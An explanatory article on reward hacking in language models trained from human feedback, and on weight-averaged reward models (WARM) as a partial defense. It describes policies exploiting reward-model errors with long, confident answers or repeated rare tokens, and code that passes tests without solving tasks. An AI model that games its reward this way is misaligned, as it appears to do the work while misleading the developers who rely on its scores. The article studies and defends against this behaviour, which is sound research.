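# Weight-averaged reward models and policies as a defense against reward hacking

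## What is reward hacking, and how is it measured?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores well on the measure its developers chose but lacks the quality that the measure was meant to represent. It is a familiar problem in language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. For chatbots, the score often comes from a second neural network, the reward model, trained on human judgments to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to write responses that it mistakenly scores highly.

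One proposed defense against reward hacking is to average the weights of several networks, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) merges several reward models into one this way. WARP, a companion method from the same year, averages the trained language models themselves. Judging whether either method works requires knowing what goes wrong in ordinary training and how to measure it.

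### Training from human feedback

The standard recipe took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model. Researchers also call a language model in this setting a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x.

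Next come preferences. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, but a new final layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), in place of a prediction about the next word. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers y⁺ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then minimizes, on average over the pairs,

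loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero. It includes only responses in the data.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. Starting from the SFT model, the developers adjust the policy π to maximize the average over its own responses of

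r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, between the policy and the SFT model. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the SFT model would rarely produce. The constant β sets how heavily the KL is penalized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

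There is also a way to use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, one draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution from the originals, and the usual formula for the distance (with natural logarithms) is

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8 this gives 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2, and for N = 1,000, 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL, although many papers have treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, so the true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The approximation is good when each response is so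 improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the N.

### Hacking a learned reward

Reward hacking of a learned reward model, often called overoptimization, occurs when further optimization raises the model's score while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. In slides for a course on training from human feedback, Lambert lists typical symptoms: long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than shorter ones, and rare tokens repeated because they trigger artifacts in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues measured one error that a policy can exploit by writing more. They had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often their larger reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

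"Reward hacking" also covers a different problem. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass automatic tests may write code that returns the expected outputs without solving the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, a category that also includes exploiting faulty tests. But test suites have no learned weights, so they can't be merged the way WARM merges reward models.

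### Proxy and control rewards

During training, the developer monitors the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. This score rises whether the responses are getting better or worse, so detecting reward hacking requires a second judge that is not used in the optimization.

The obvious way to measure reward hacking is to have people judge the policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. This is good evidence that the effect is real and not an artifact of simulation, but human comparisons are expensive, and many are needed to trace how quality changes with optimization.

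Most later work therefore instead uses a separate, usually stronger reward model, whose score is the control reward. In some experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, this model also labels the preference data used to train the proxy. Its score then counts as the true reward by definition, and the papers call it the gold reward.

One riddle from Gao and colleagues shows how the two scores come apart. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water, and a small proxy model picks the best of N answers. With N = 10 it picks the sponge, which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100 it picks a rambling answer about a tornado, which raises the proxy score to 0.90 and lowers the gold score to −0.34. (With N = 30,000 it arrives at a pothole, which the gold model scores higher than the sponge. Single prompts are noisy, and the pattern becomes clean only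 on average over many.)

A control model makes errors too, and may share some of them with the proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this correlation, and also that their method cannot detect differences between what labelers choose and what people actually want. A falling control reward is strong evidence of hacking, but a rising one is weaker evidence against it.

### The curves of 2022

The experiments of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI remain the reference point. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold judge and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. From these labels the authors trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they optimized policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. These are small models by the standards of 2026. The authors plotted gold reward against d = √KL, setting the SFT model's average score to zero, and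 found that two simple formulas fit:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gold reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e, or about 2.7, times the peak distance. The authors chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it also fit the later results up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10.

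Larger proxies did better, and the improvement was smooth. For reinforcement learning, the authors could hold α fixed across proxy sizes, with only β shrinking as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

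However, KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning raised KL far more than best-of-N did for the same gain, and some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

The KL penalty is standard practice, but in their experiments it raised the policy's proxy reward at a given KL and not its gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-reward curve, much as stopping early would. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage but does not raise the KL-reward front (the best reward reached at each level of KL), so a method that raised the front would offer an improvement that the penalty did not provide here.

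If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward adds an average of Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward, or half a point when the variances are equal. Noise of this kind slows the gain in true reward but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a breakdown in the relation between proxy and gold reward as optimization moves responses away from the reward model's training data. On this account, a defense that only cancels independent noise would leave much of the decline in place.

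### What later work changed

The hump has turned up well outside the original setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fit their results well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, which is the best-of-N formula. The rise and fall is thus better established than the exact algebra. (The logarithmic form also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which its authors concede cannot be right.)

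Optimizing a proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that select among samples, including best-of-N. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem also allows true reward to improve steadily, decline steadily, or fall and then rise. The theorem gives a reason to expect a single best stopping point when hacking occurs. It also offers an explanation of why selection goes wrong: the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overvalued the prize.

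The argument about noise also needs a qualification, because it assumed that large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but the authors expect that future sources of reward could differ.

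Collecting fresh preferences is the most direct remedy. Gao and colleagues reasoned that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add βd log k to the final gold reward if the constants stay the same across rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains diminished after the third, and every design they tried still overoptimized slightly after the fourth.

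Most recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they derived a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget doesn't raise the ceiling without more data. They tested the dependence on data with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hardly settled, but √M explained only 80.3%. With either logarithmic form, the gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

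Their ceiling applies to any method of turning the comparisons into a reward model. In their theory, averaging several reward models trained on the same comparisons could bring a policy closer to the ceiling but could not raise the ceiling itself. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of one response carries no information about the quality of another, whereas real reward models depend on generalizing from one response to another.

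### The two weaknesses that averaging targets

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two problems in the reward model. One is distribution shift: the model has to score responses unlike those in its training data, and the mismatch grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the SFT model's responses is generally not the one that best fits the trained policy's. As a result, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons drawn from the SFT model.

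The other problem is inconsistent preference labels. Labelers get tired, misread the task, fall back on easy cues such as length or politeness, and sometimes disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ramé and colleagues cite this figure as low, while Ouyang and colleagues, who reported it, called it "quite high" for so complex a task. If each pair had one right verdict, and all labelers independently reached it equally often, 72.6% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. About one label in six would then be wrong, and a large network can memorize many of those labels. Some of the disagreement surely reflects real differences in taste, though, and in those cases no single label is right.

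There are two basic ways to combine reward models in the hope of reducing such errors. Weight averaging takes networks of the same architecture and averages each weight across them, which yields one network that needs no more compute to run than any of the originals. A prediction ensemble keeps all the networks, runs each on the same response and averages their scores, so the compute it needs grows with the number of networks.

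## Why can the weights of separately trained networks be averaged?

Averaging the scores of several networks is an obvious way to combine them, but it is much less obvious why averaging their weights would work. The effect of each weight depends on the other weights in its network, and two networks that behave identically can have entirely different weights.

A tiny network is enough to show the problem. It takes one number x and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies relu, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the two. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, it computes

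relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

Swapping the units gives input weights of −1 and 1 and output weights of −1 and 1. The network still computes x, because it adds the same two terms in the other order. But the average of the two sets of weights is zero in every position, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Researchers call this freedom to reorder units permutation symmetry. A layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) details further symmetries in transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. One can reorder a transformer's attention heads, rotate the internal representation that runs through all its layers, or rescale some weights and cancel the change in the next layer, without altering the output. Nothing makes two networks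 that start from different random weights settle on the same arrangement.

### Averaging near a shared start

The difficulty largely goes away if the networks begin as copies of one another and don't move far. Take the first network again and train two copies of it separately. For x > 0 only the first unit is active. Suppose that one copy raises this unit's input weight from 1 to 1.1, and the other raises its output weight from 1 to 1.1. Each copy now computes 1.1x, so the average of their predictions is also 1.1x. The averaged weights are 1.05 in both places, and they give

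1.05 × 1.05 × x = 1.1025x

The discrepancy of 0.0025x is small compared with the change of 0.1x that each copy learned. If each copy raises its weight by δ instead of 0.1, averaging the weights gives δ²x/4 more than averaging the predictions. Halving δ cuts the discrepancy to a quarter, while increasing δ tenfold, to 1, raises it to 0.25x. A Taylor expansion extends this reasoning to large networks, but only experiments can show whether real fine-tuned networks stay close enough for it to apply.

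### Linear mode connectivity

The experiments examine the straight line between two sets of weights, φ₁ and φ₂. Each point on it is a network with weights (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and λ = ½ is the plain average. For reward models, Ramé and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response at least as high as the rejected one. Linear mode connectivity then means that, for every λ,

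Acc( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂)

If one reward model gets 76% of the pairs right and another gets 77%, the model made by averaging their weights should get at least 76.5% right. This is a pattern seen in experiments, not a theorem, so it may hold on one test set and fail on another.

In 2024 Ramé and colleagues checked this inequality on pairs of small PaLM-XXS reward models, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries from a different distribution than the training data. It held for models that had seen the data in different orders, models trained at different learning rates, and models started from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run. But the plotted accuracies range only from about 75.8% to 76.5%, so averaging two models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

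Older papers use a slightly looser measure, the error barrier, which is the highest error anywhere on the line minus the mean error of the two endpoints. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) counts two networks as connected if the barrier is below 2%, which allows for noise.

### Where the connection comes from

Frankle and colleagues tested how much the randomness of training determines where a network ends up. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error along the line between the two sets of trained weights. When the copies were trained separately from the very beginning, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both started from the same random weights. The only exception was the smallest network,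 which classified handwritten digits.

Copies did stay connected to the end of training, however, when they first shared enough of it. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, sharing the first 3% was enough. The larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, needed about 20%. Having less time left to drift apart does not seem to explain why late copies stay connected. When copies of two smaller networks received a full-length training run from the branching point, the barriers were indistinguishable from before.

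Fine-tuning fits this pattern because pre-training is the long shared stretch of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and clip art. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks. They did find barriers between networks trained on the new task from random weights, even when both networks started from the same weights.

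The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in weight space. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, against 822 for two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the gap was much smaller (200 against 255), but the fine-tuned networks still had far more similar internal features. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, features from an early block of layers scored 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the pair trained from scratch. Shared pre-training seems to matter because it gives matching units in the two networks the same role, which distance in weight space only partly reflects.

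The alternative to a shared history is to realign the networks after training. Li and Shen tried this on language models that had been pre-trained separately. For two versions of the one-billion-parameter model Pythia, the barrier on the straight line between them was 4.60 in the usual loss, so the merged network gave the correct next token only about a hundredth of its former probability (as a geometric mean). Matching up similar weights didn't help, and the barrier was then 4.75. But when they used gradient descent to search for symmetry transformations that lowered the loss along the line, the barrier fell to 0.23. The method was much less successful on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, and it needs networks with compatible architectures and vocabularies. WARM takes the simpler route of giving all its reward models the same pre-training. A prediction ensemble, by contrast, can mix reward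 models with unrelated origins.

### Close enough to connect, different enough to help

Averaging networks can improve on the individual networks only if their errors differ, so connectivity alone is not enough. A network is perfectly connected to itself, for example, but averaging it with itself returns the same network.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, showed that ordinary tuning runs can produce networks whose weights can be averaged. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best result and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet 72 times and averaged the resulting models in two ways. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup adds them one at a time, from most to least accurate on held-out data, and keeps each only if the accuracy of the average does not fall.

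| | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models. Both soups gained most on the shifted test sets, which contain sketches, unusual viewpoints and other images unlike the training photos. That is encouraging for reward models, which have to score responses unlike those they learned from. The results were weaker for text. With the language model BERT, the greedy soup gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two classification tasks and nothing on two others.

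The tension is clearest in the effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging weights and averaging predictions gave similar, mediocre results at low rates, and that both did well at moderate rates. At high rates, averaging predictions worked better because barriers had appeared between some of the networks. The greedy procedure tended to leave those networks out because they were also less accurate individually.

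A paper by some of the same people who later worked on WARM, or at least by its first author, puts the trade-off into a formula. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call their method DiWA. For M networks from similar but separate runs, and with squared error as the loss, they show that

expected error = bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + a locality term

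Bias is the error in the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how much the predictions of individual runs vary around that average, and covariance measures how far two runs err in the same direction. The locality term grows with the squared distance between the weights and their average, as the discrepancy did in the small example above.

Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Averaging ten networks reduces the total of those two terms from 1 to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and adding more networks can't bring it below 0.5. If more varied training lowers the covariance to 0.2, the total for ten networks falls to 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. But more varied training tends to move the networks' weights further apart, which raises the locality term.

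DiWA therefore varies the data order and the training settings, but only mildly, and starts every run from the same pre-trained network. When Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues used extreme settings, or gave each run a different random output layer, the averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks. The output layer also matters for reward models because each one gets a new layer to produce its score. DiWA's best version and WARM both address this with linear probing. They train the new layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, and begin every run from the result.

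On DomainBed, a set of image tasks whose test images come from a different domain than the training images, averaging the weights from 60 such runs gave 68.0% accuracy. The best previous method, which averaged weights along a single run, had reached 66.9%. Averaging across runs helped more because networks from different runs were more diverse than those from a single run.

The formula also implies that averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues argue that variance dominates when the inputs become unfamiliar, and bias when the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. Weight averaging did not help in their example of the second case, which uses colored digits whose color predicts the label in training and the opposite label at test time. Reward models can face both kinds of shift, because a policy may produce unfamiliar text and may also break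 a pattern that held in the preference data, such as longer answers being better.

### Where fine-tuned language models disconnect

Shared pre-training does not guarantee a connection. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the data order and the starting values of the output layer. The models did similarly well on the ordinary test set, but some had learned the shortcut of accepting any second sentence made of the same words as the first. For example, they would accept that "The cat scared the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat".

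A diagnostic set built to defeat the shortcut separated the models that relied on it from those that didn't. The five best and five worst models on this set were then compared by measuring the loss along the line between each pair's weights. Models within each group were connected, but loss barriers separated the two groups, even though the loss was measured on ordinary data rather than the diagnostic set. Longer training did not generally fix this. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better group, while those deep in the shortcut group became more entrenched. An algorithm for reordering units found no permutation that connected the two groups, though one may exist.

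This is the most worrying result for weight-averaged reward models. Two reward models with the same test accuracy might rely on different cues, one on content and the other on length, and their average could then land on a barrier. Linear probing removes one of the two differences between the BERT runs, but the data order still differs. A developer can test for a barrier before using the average, but passing the test doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the models that relied on shortcuts also connected to one another. Testing pairs is also not enough. Juneja and colleagues point out that an average of three or more networks can have a high loss even when every pair connects, and WARM averages up to ten.

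These were small models by current standards, and larger ones may average better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger language models tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse, but that even small changes in some directions do severe damage. The difference between two fine-tuned models is not a random direction, so tolerance of random changes is only indirect evidence that the models will average well.

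Most recent experiments merge models trained for different tasks, which is harder than merging repeated runs on one preference dataset. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models on each of eight language tasks, then averaged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model. Plain averaging lost between 14% and 29% of the fine-tuned models' performance, depending on the base model. The losses also varied widely by task. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 96.0% to 94.5%, while accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 88.0% to 63.2%. Conflicts between the models' internal representations predicted the losses much better than conflicts between individual weight changes, which barely predicted them.

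Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5 solved 84.4% and 81.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but a merge of the two solved only 22.0%. The merged model was the base model plus half the average of the two models' rescaled changes from it, so it was not an exact midpoint. Seven of the 22 merges they examined performed far below the base model.

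Like Cao and colleagues, they found that counting opposite signs in the weight changes did not predict failure. A score based on the size of the disagreement worked better and flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the harmless ones. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 new merges in advance and got 12 right. One of the new merges combined two models they had trained themselves, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. More training at a higher learning rate made each model better in its own domain but pushed the pair past the danger threshold, and their plain average collapsed.

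## How is a weight-averaged reward model built, and how far did it resist hacking?

WARM avoids the conditions that broke most of those merges. Its reward models all learn the same task from the same preference data, and they start from nearly the same weights. Ramé and colleagues take an SFT model, attach a scoring layer to it, fine-tune M copies as reward models and average the results:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

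Here φ₁ stands for all the weights of the first reward model, φ₂ for those of the second, and so on. The average has the same size and architecture as each of the models it combines, so it can replace an ordinary reward model in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning without any other change.

### From one language model to ten reward models

Ramé and colleagues first train the scoring layer by linear probing, then start every reward model with that same layer. If the layer started from random weights, the first steps of training would distort the features beneath it to fit an arbitrary scoring rule. Starting with a trained layer keeps the features closer to their original values, which makes the finished networks easier to average.

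Each copy then trains on the preference data for 10,000 steps, with 128 comparisons per step. Each copy gets the data in a different order and uses slightly different settings. The learning rate is 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, is 5% or 10%. These ranges are narrow because earlier work with DiWA found that extreme settings can ruin the average.

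The copies also start from different checkpoints of the 12,000-step supervised fine-tuning run, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, but all receive the same scoring layer. This variant is called Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because a diagram of the runs fans out from one pre-trained model and closes at the average. An older method, model ratatouille, obtained varied starting points by fine-tuning on additional tasks. Baklava doesn't need those tasks, because its checkpoints come from a supervised fine-tuning run that is needed anyway. Checkpoints from too early in the run make the reward models much less accurate.

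Training a single reward model and averaging several checkpoints from that run would take even less compute. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of one run, and accuracy improved less than when they averaged separate runs. They attribute this to early checkpoints being less accurate and late ones being too similar for their errors to cancel. They call it a negative result in the conference version of the paper. It agrees with the DomainBed experiments, in which averaging across runs also beat averaging along one run, although the published comparison for reward models covers only one pair of checkpoints. Baklava avoids the problem because each of its checkpoints goes through its own full reward-model training.

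### Choosing the ingredients

For their main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 shifted comparisons mentioned earlier. WARM with M = 2 averages the weights of the two most accurate models, M = 6 averages those of the top six, and M = 10 averages those of all ten. Each model counts equally in the average.

To check the ranking, the researchers added the ten models to the average one at a time in five different orders: from best to worst, from worst to best, in two random orders, and with the best model first and the others in random order. Adding them from best to worst worked reliably. All the accuracies lie between roughly 75% and 77%, so neither the choice of models nor the averaging changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points. With 92,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.14 points if the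 pairs are independent. This is small enough to distinguish the best models from the worst, but models next to each other in the ranking could easily have swapped places by chance. The researchers suspect that the greedy procedure from model soups, which keeps a model only if it improves the average, would do better than a fixed ranking.

The ranking also depends on unusually helpful data. The shifted comparisons include summaries written by policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they resemble what a reward model has to judge late in training. To get such data, a developer must first train a policy against an earlier reward model, then collect preference labels for its summaries. A developer who could rank models only on ordinary held-out data might choose worse models to average. This doesn't bias the comparison between WARM and the best single model, since both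 were chosen using the same data.

### The cost of averaging

Averaging M reward models with WARM takes M separate training runs, and more if the developer discards some of the models. The M = 6 average in these experiments took ten runs, because the models could be ranked only after all ten were trained. The runs can happen in parallel on separate machines that never communicate. WARM may add little extra training for a developer who already tries several settings to find the best reward model, since it uses models that would otherwise be thrown away.

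After averaging, only one model has to run. In their slides on the method, Ramé and colleagues list reward models of one billion parameters and a policy of eight billion. At those sizes, a prediction ensemble of ten reward models would hold ten billion parameters in memory, more than the policy, and would run all ten networks on every response. The WARM average of the same ten models holds one billion parameters and runs once per response.

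The drawback of this saving is that a weight average gives only one score, so a developer loses a warning that an ensemble provides. The members of an ensemble score each response separately, and the developer can treat wide disagreement among them as a sign that the response is unfamiliar.

### The test bed

The experiments, published in January 2024, test policies on summarizing Reddit posts. The posts come from TL;DR, a dataset of 123,000 posts that researchers often use to test methods of learning from preferences. The training comparisons contain summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had generated with versions of GPT-3, but Ramé and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. They prompted it to reason step by step before choosing the better summary, and showed it each pair in both orders because language models can favor whichever answer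 comes first.

The reward models are PaLM-XXS networks with one billion parameters, and the policies are PaLM-XS networks with eight billion. Both are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Two models are used to measure hacking. The first is a control reward model built on PaLM-XS, which is larger than the proxies and was pre-trained separately. It agreed with the labels on 80.1% of the shifted comparisons, compared with about 76% for the proxies. The second is PaLM-L itself, which compares summaries from two policies to produce a win rate.

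Some of the experiments repeat the training with 25% of the labels deliberately swapped, to imitate careless or inconsistent labelers.

### Selecting the best of N summaries

In the best-of-N tests, each reward model picked one summary from a set of candidates. Ramé and colleagues generated the candidates with two SFT models. A PaLM model wrote eight summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a model with Google's older T5 architecture wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts.

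On the T5 summaries, WARM's choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons against a randomly chosen summary. Most of that success comes from selection rather than averaging, because the single reward models also beat random choice by a wide margin. Comparing the reward models' choices with one another is more informative. Every other reward model's choices won less than half of their comparisons against those of WARM with M = 6. The lowest win rates were roughly 38% with clean labels and 30% with swapped ones.

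The control reward ranked the methods in the same way. WARM with M = 2 scored higher than either of its two ingredients and higher than a prediction ensemble of the same two models, and M = 6 scored higher still. But these gains were modest compared with the gain from choosing among more candidates. On the T5 summaries with clean labels, going from one candidate to 1,000 raised the control reward from about 3 to about 7, while using WARM instead of the best single model added at most about 0.35. On the PaLM summaries, where there were only eight candidates, WARM added at most about 0.14. Averaging helped more when a quarter of the labels were swapped, with the largest gains rising to about 0.6 on the T5 summaries and about 0.25 on the PaLM summaries.

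Accuracy did not fully predict a single reward model's usefulness. In the T5 test with clean labels, the second most accurate model chose better summaries than the most accurate one, according to the control reward. The "best single model" used as the baseline throughout these experiments is therefore the most accurate on the shifted comparisons, but not necessarily the best at guiding a policy.

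Ramé and colleagues also repeated the best-of-N test in the style of Gao and colleagues, with the control model labeling the training data, which removes any doubt about whether the judge is right. WARM again outscored the single models and the two-model ensemble, but its largest advantage over the best single model shrank to about 0.13 points, roughly a third of its size with PaLM-L's labels. They observed that changing the labeler also changed how diverse the reward models were, which could explain some of the difference. They preferred PaLM-L's labels, which they considered more realistic.

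Best-of-N sampling did not produce reward hacking here. With WARM as the selector, the results kept improving up to 1,000 candidates. However, this range covers a KL of at most 5.9, and reinforcement learning took the policies to a much higher KL.

### Training policies against the average

For reinforcement learning, Ramé and colleagues used a modified version of REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of its kind. The policy writes a summary y of a post x, and the proxy scores it. A second network, the value model, predicts what score the policy should expect. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights in the direction

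(reward − expected reward) × ∇ log π(y|x)

which makes a summary more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The usual KL penalty applies as well. With 128 summaries per step, a policy trained for 3,500 steps has learned from the scores of 448,000 summaries.

The control reward rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Averaging more reward models raised the control reward that the policies reached and delayed the fall. Ramé and colleagues report that the policy trained against WARM with M = 6 reached its highest control reward at step 3,500. The highest control reward in the main experiment was about 11. Averaging delayed reward hacking and made it less damaging, but did not eliminate it.

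WARM raised the control reward at a given KL, so slower training alone can't explain why the reward fell later. If the averaged model gave less varied scores than a single one, each update would be smaller and the fall would come later, but the policy would still move along the same KL-reward front. Gao and colleagues had found that the KL penalty did not improve this front. Their warning that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods applies less here, because all the policies used the same algorithm and differed only in the reward model.

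Going from M = 6 to M = 10 delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four reward models, which make up 40% of the ten-model average, were individually less accurate. Diminishing returns may also have contributed. In the earlier example with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the combined error from those two sources is 1 for a single model, 0.75 for two, 0.58 for six and 0.55 for ten. The last four models would therefore have reduced the error only slightly even if all ten had been equally good.

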